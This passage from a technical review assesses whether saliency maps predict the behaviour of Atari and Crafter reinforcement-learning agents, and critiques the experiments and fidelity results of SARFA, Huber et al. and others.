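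They then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials with both balls in play, and counted which ball the agents hit. On average, the agents in each group mostly hit the ball they attended to more. The distractor agents also still sometimes hit the yellow ball, in line with the attention they still gave it, even though hitting it earned them nothing.

Saliency does match behaviour here, but the match is easy to predict without a map, because an agent that earns a point every time it hits the yellow ball will learn to hit it. Saliency would be more useful if it predicted differences that the rewards don't. For example, among the 20 distractor agents, those with more attention on the yellow ball might hit it more often. Beylier and colleagues have the data to check this, but they report only the comparison between versions.

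They also write that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences, and conclude that the choices weren't due to simple visual cues. But their appendix says only that they trained new agents with the colours swapped and measured the attention on each ball. They don't report which ball these agents hit. Under the usual conversion to greyscale, their white also has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and their yellow 226, so the two balls looked almost the same to the agents with or without the swap.

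A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press the correct button. The agents paid more attention to signals from the arm's joints than to visual input, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the buttons' positions. They trained another ten agents with buttons that moved around, and these agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons. But the new agents had hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they kept reaching for the old positions.

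All three experiments concern which inputs matter to an agent, and none tests a claim about strategy, such as aiming at a tunnel or avoiding nearby enemies. The experiment with recoloured bricks comes closest to showing that a saliency map can reveal something useful that isn't obvious from watching the agent play.

### Saliency for a single action

Other researchers have tried to improve the maps. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, SARFA, in *Explain Your Move*. They presented it at the same conference as Atrey and colleagues' paper, so it was not a reply to that work.

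Their complaint about earlier maps is that a region can be bright without having much to do with the action the agent chose. Removing a queen from a chessboard makes nearly every move worse, so older methods mark the queen even when it plays no part in the move. SARFA turns the Q-values into proportions with softmax and measures how much the proportion for the chosen action, $\hat a$, falls when something in the image changes:

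$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $P$ is that proportion, $s$ is the original state and $s'$ the altered one. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the rest, and measures how much the balance among those other actions has shifted. The measure, $D_{KL}$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, and is 0 if they are identical. The final score combines the two parts:

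$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A region gets a high score if changing it makes the chosen action much less attractive without affecting how the other actions compare with each other.

The example at the start of this reference, in which regions A, B and C had the same perturbation saliency, shows the difference. With logits in place of Q-values, SARFA's scores for the action "right" are:

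| Region | Effect of blurring it | Perturbation saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right becomes less likely | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| B | Right becomes more likely | 0.52 | −0.49 |
| C | No change in behaviour | 0.52 | 0 |

Puri and colleagues intend scores to lie between 0 and 1, so region B would presumably not count as salient. Only region A, which supports the agent's choice, stays bright.

This fixes a real fault, but the evidence that SARFA works on Atari agents is slight. Puri and colleagues show example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, and their measurements are all from chess. They gave 40 players 15 puzzles each, with or without a saliency map. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 57% with no map. With maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method they solved 41%, and with Iyer and colleagues' method only 25%. (The text describes that last method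 as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.)

So a bad saliency map can be worse than no map, at least in chess. But a player who solves more puzzles has learned something about chess, not necessarily about the program that chose the moves. SARFA also still scores patches of the screen rather than concepts such as a tunnel.

### Comparing the maps

Huber and colleagues objected to Atrey and colleagues' reliance on inspection by eye, and measured the fidelity of five saliency methods by computer. They used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 game states from each.

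Their main test starts with a frame in which every pixel is black or random. It then restores the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those the map marks as most salient. After each step, the agent's network processes the partly restored frame. If the map is accurate, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. The score is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better.

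They measured two outputs: the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is overall, and the advantage, which leaves that out. These are the results for Ms. Pac-Man, leaving out a method called LIME that didn't come first on any measure in that game:

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
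| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method was best on every measure. SARFA had the best advantage score when the hidden pixels were black, but did worse than a random map when the hidden pixels were random. These results depended largely on how the map was made. When Huber and colleagues changed SARFA to blur regions instead of covering them with black, it had the best advantage score with random pixels (1.12), but its scores with black pixels fell to about the level of a random map.

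A saliency map can therefore be accurate only for a particular kind of change to the game. A researcher who wants to predict how an agent will react to a missing enemy should probably make the map by covering enemies with the background, and shouldn't expect that map to predict what happens when an enemy changes colour.

Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they examined marked the displayed score, while all the other methods regularly did. They point out that the score is a good indicator of the state's value. It may shift all the Q-values together without changing which action is best, and SARFA ignores such shifts. Atrey and colleagues' Amidar agent could be used to test this. False scores seemed to change how that agent played, so if SARFA works, its maps of that agent should mark the score at least some of the time, but nobody appears to have checked whether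 they do.

(Huber and colleagues' appendix gives $K$ as the divergence itself, not $1/(1+D_{KL})$. That would make a score rise when the other actions are more disturbed, the reverse of what Puri and colleagues intended. It may just be a slip in the write-up.)

Their other test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should change a lot. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed relatively little when the output layer became random, which is worrying because that layer turns the network's internal features into a choice of action. This is probably because their formula adds up the changes in all the logits, and even a random output layer tends to turn a large change in the hidden layer into large changes in the logits. When Huber and colleagues used only the output for the chosen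 action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

The same problem affects one of Beylier and colleagues' safeguards. Their profiles from relevance propagation take the output layer into account. But when they repeated the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, they measured changes in the last hidden layer instead of the output. Those maps would stay the same if someone replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers. The maps' agreement with the main results is therefore good evidence about which objects the network represents strongly, but weaker evidence about which ones affect its actions.

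### When the answer is known

A saliency map is easier to judge when the researcher already knows what the agent depends on. Greydanus and colleagues tried to create such a case with the hint pixels described earlier, which encoded an expert's preferred action. They stopped training after 3 million frames, when the agents with real hints and the control agents with random hints all scored at or above human level.

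The maps marked the hint pixels and also changed what people thought the agents with real hints were using. After watching ordinary video, 68% of the students surveyed said such an agent relied mainly on the ball. With saliency maps, 68% named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, perhaps because the maps highlighted both in some frames.

This experiment is incomplete as a positive control because Greydanus and colleagues don't report changing the hints after training. If they had made the pixels point to the wrong action, an agent that relied on them should have played badly, and a control agent should have played as before. Without that test, the only evidence that the agents relied on the hints is how they were trained and the maps themselves. The agents probably did rely on them, since copying the hint is much easier than learning Breakout. Still, the experiment shows only that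 the maps can find a planted cue, not that they can predict how an agent will behave when the cue is wrong.

### Other recent tests

Because Pong agents failed against a motionless opponent, Blüml and colleagues argued that saliency maps "do not explain the core reasoning". But the case fits Beylier and colleagues' results fairly well. Changing how a salient paddle moved lowered the agents' scores, so saliency again predicted which object mattered. The saliency maps didn't show that the agents used the paddle as a clue to the ball's height, but neither does the fall in score alone. That explanation is convincing because we also know that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball.

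*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) edited the state of a game to find out what an agent's critic had learned. The paper shows how to test a more complicated claim, but its results don't bear on whether saliency predicts behaviour, because it made no saliency maps. The game was Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The agent trained with PPO and received a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels.

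Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond of a game. They made four versions of each: with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, whereas random guessing would pick that version 25% of the time. They concluded that the critic had learned when a diamond can be collected.

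That doesn't quite follow, because a critic that valued diamonds and pickaxes independently would also assign a higher value to having both. One would need to show that a diamond adds more value when the agent has a pickaxe than when it doesn't. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water, measuring how much value visible water added at different levels of thirst and health. In 82% of 9,473 states, it added the most when the agent was both very thirsty and in poor health.

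An ordinary saliency map changes one thing at a time, so it can't show whether the critic has learned how two objects are related. If an agent has a diamond in front of it and a pickaxe in hand, removing either would lower the critic's value estimate, so both would be bright in either case. The same is true of a ball and a tunnel in Breakout. However, Naderi and colleagues studied only the critic of one trained agent, and a similar test of whether a Breakout agent aims at the tunnel would have to measure the actor's choices.
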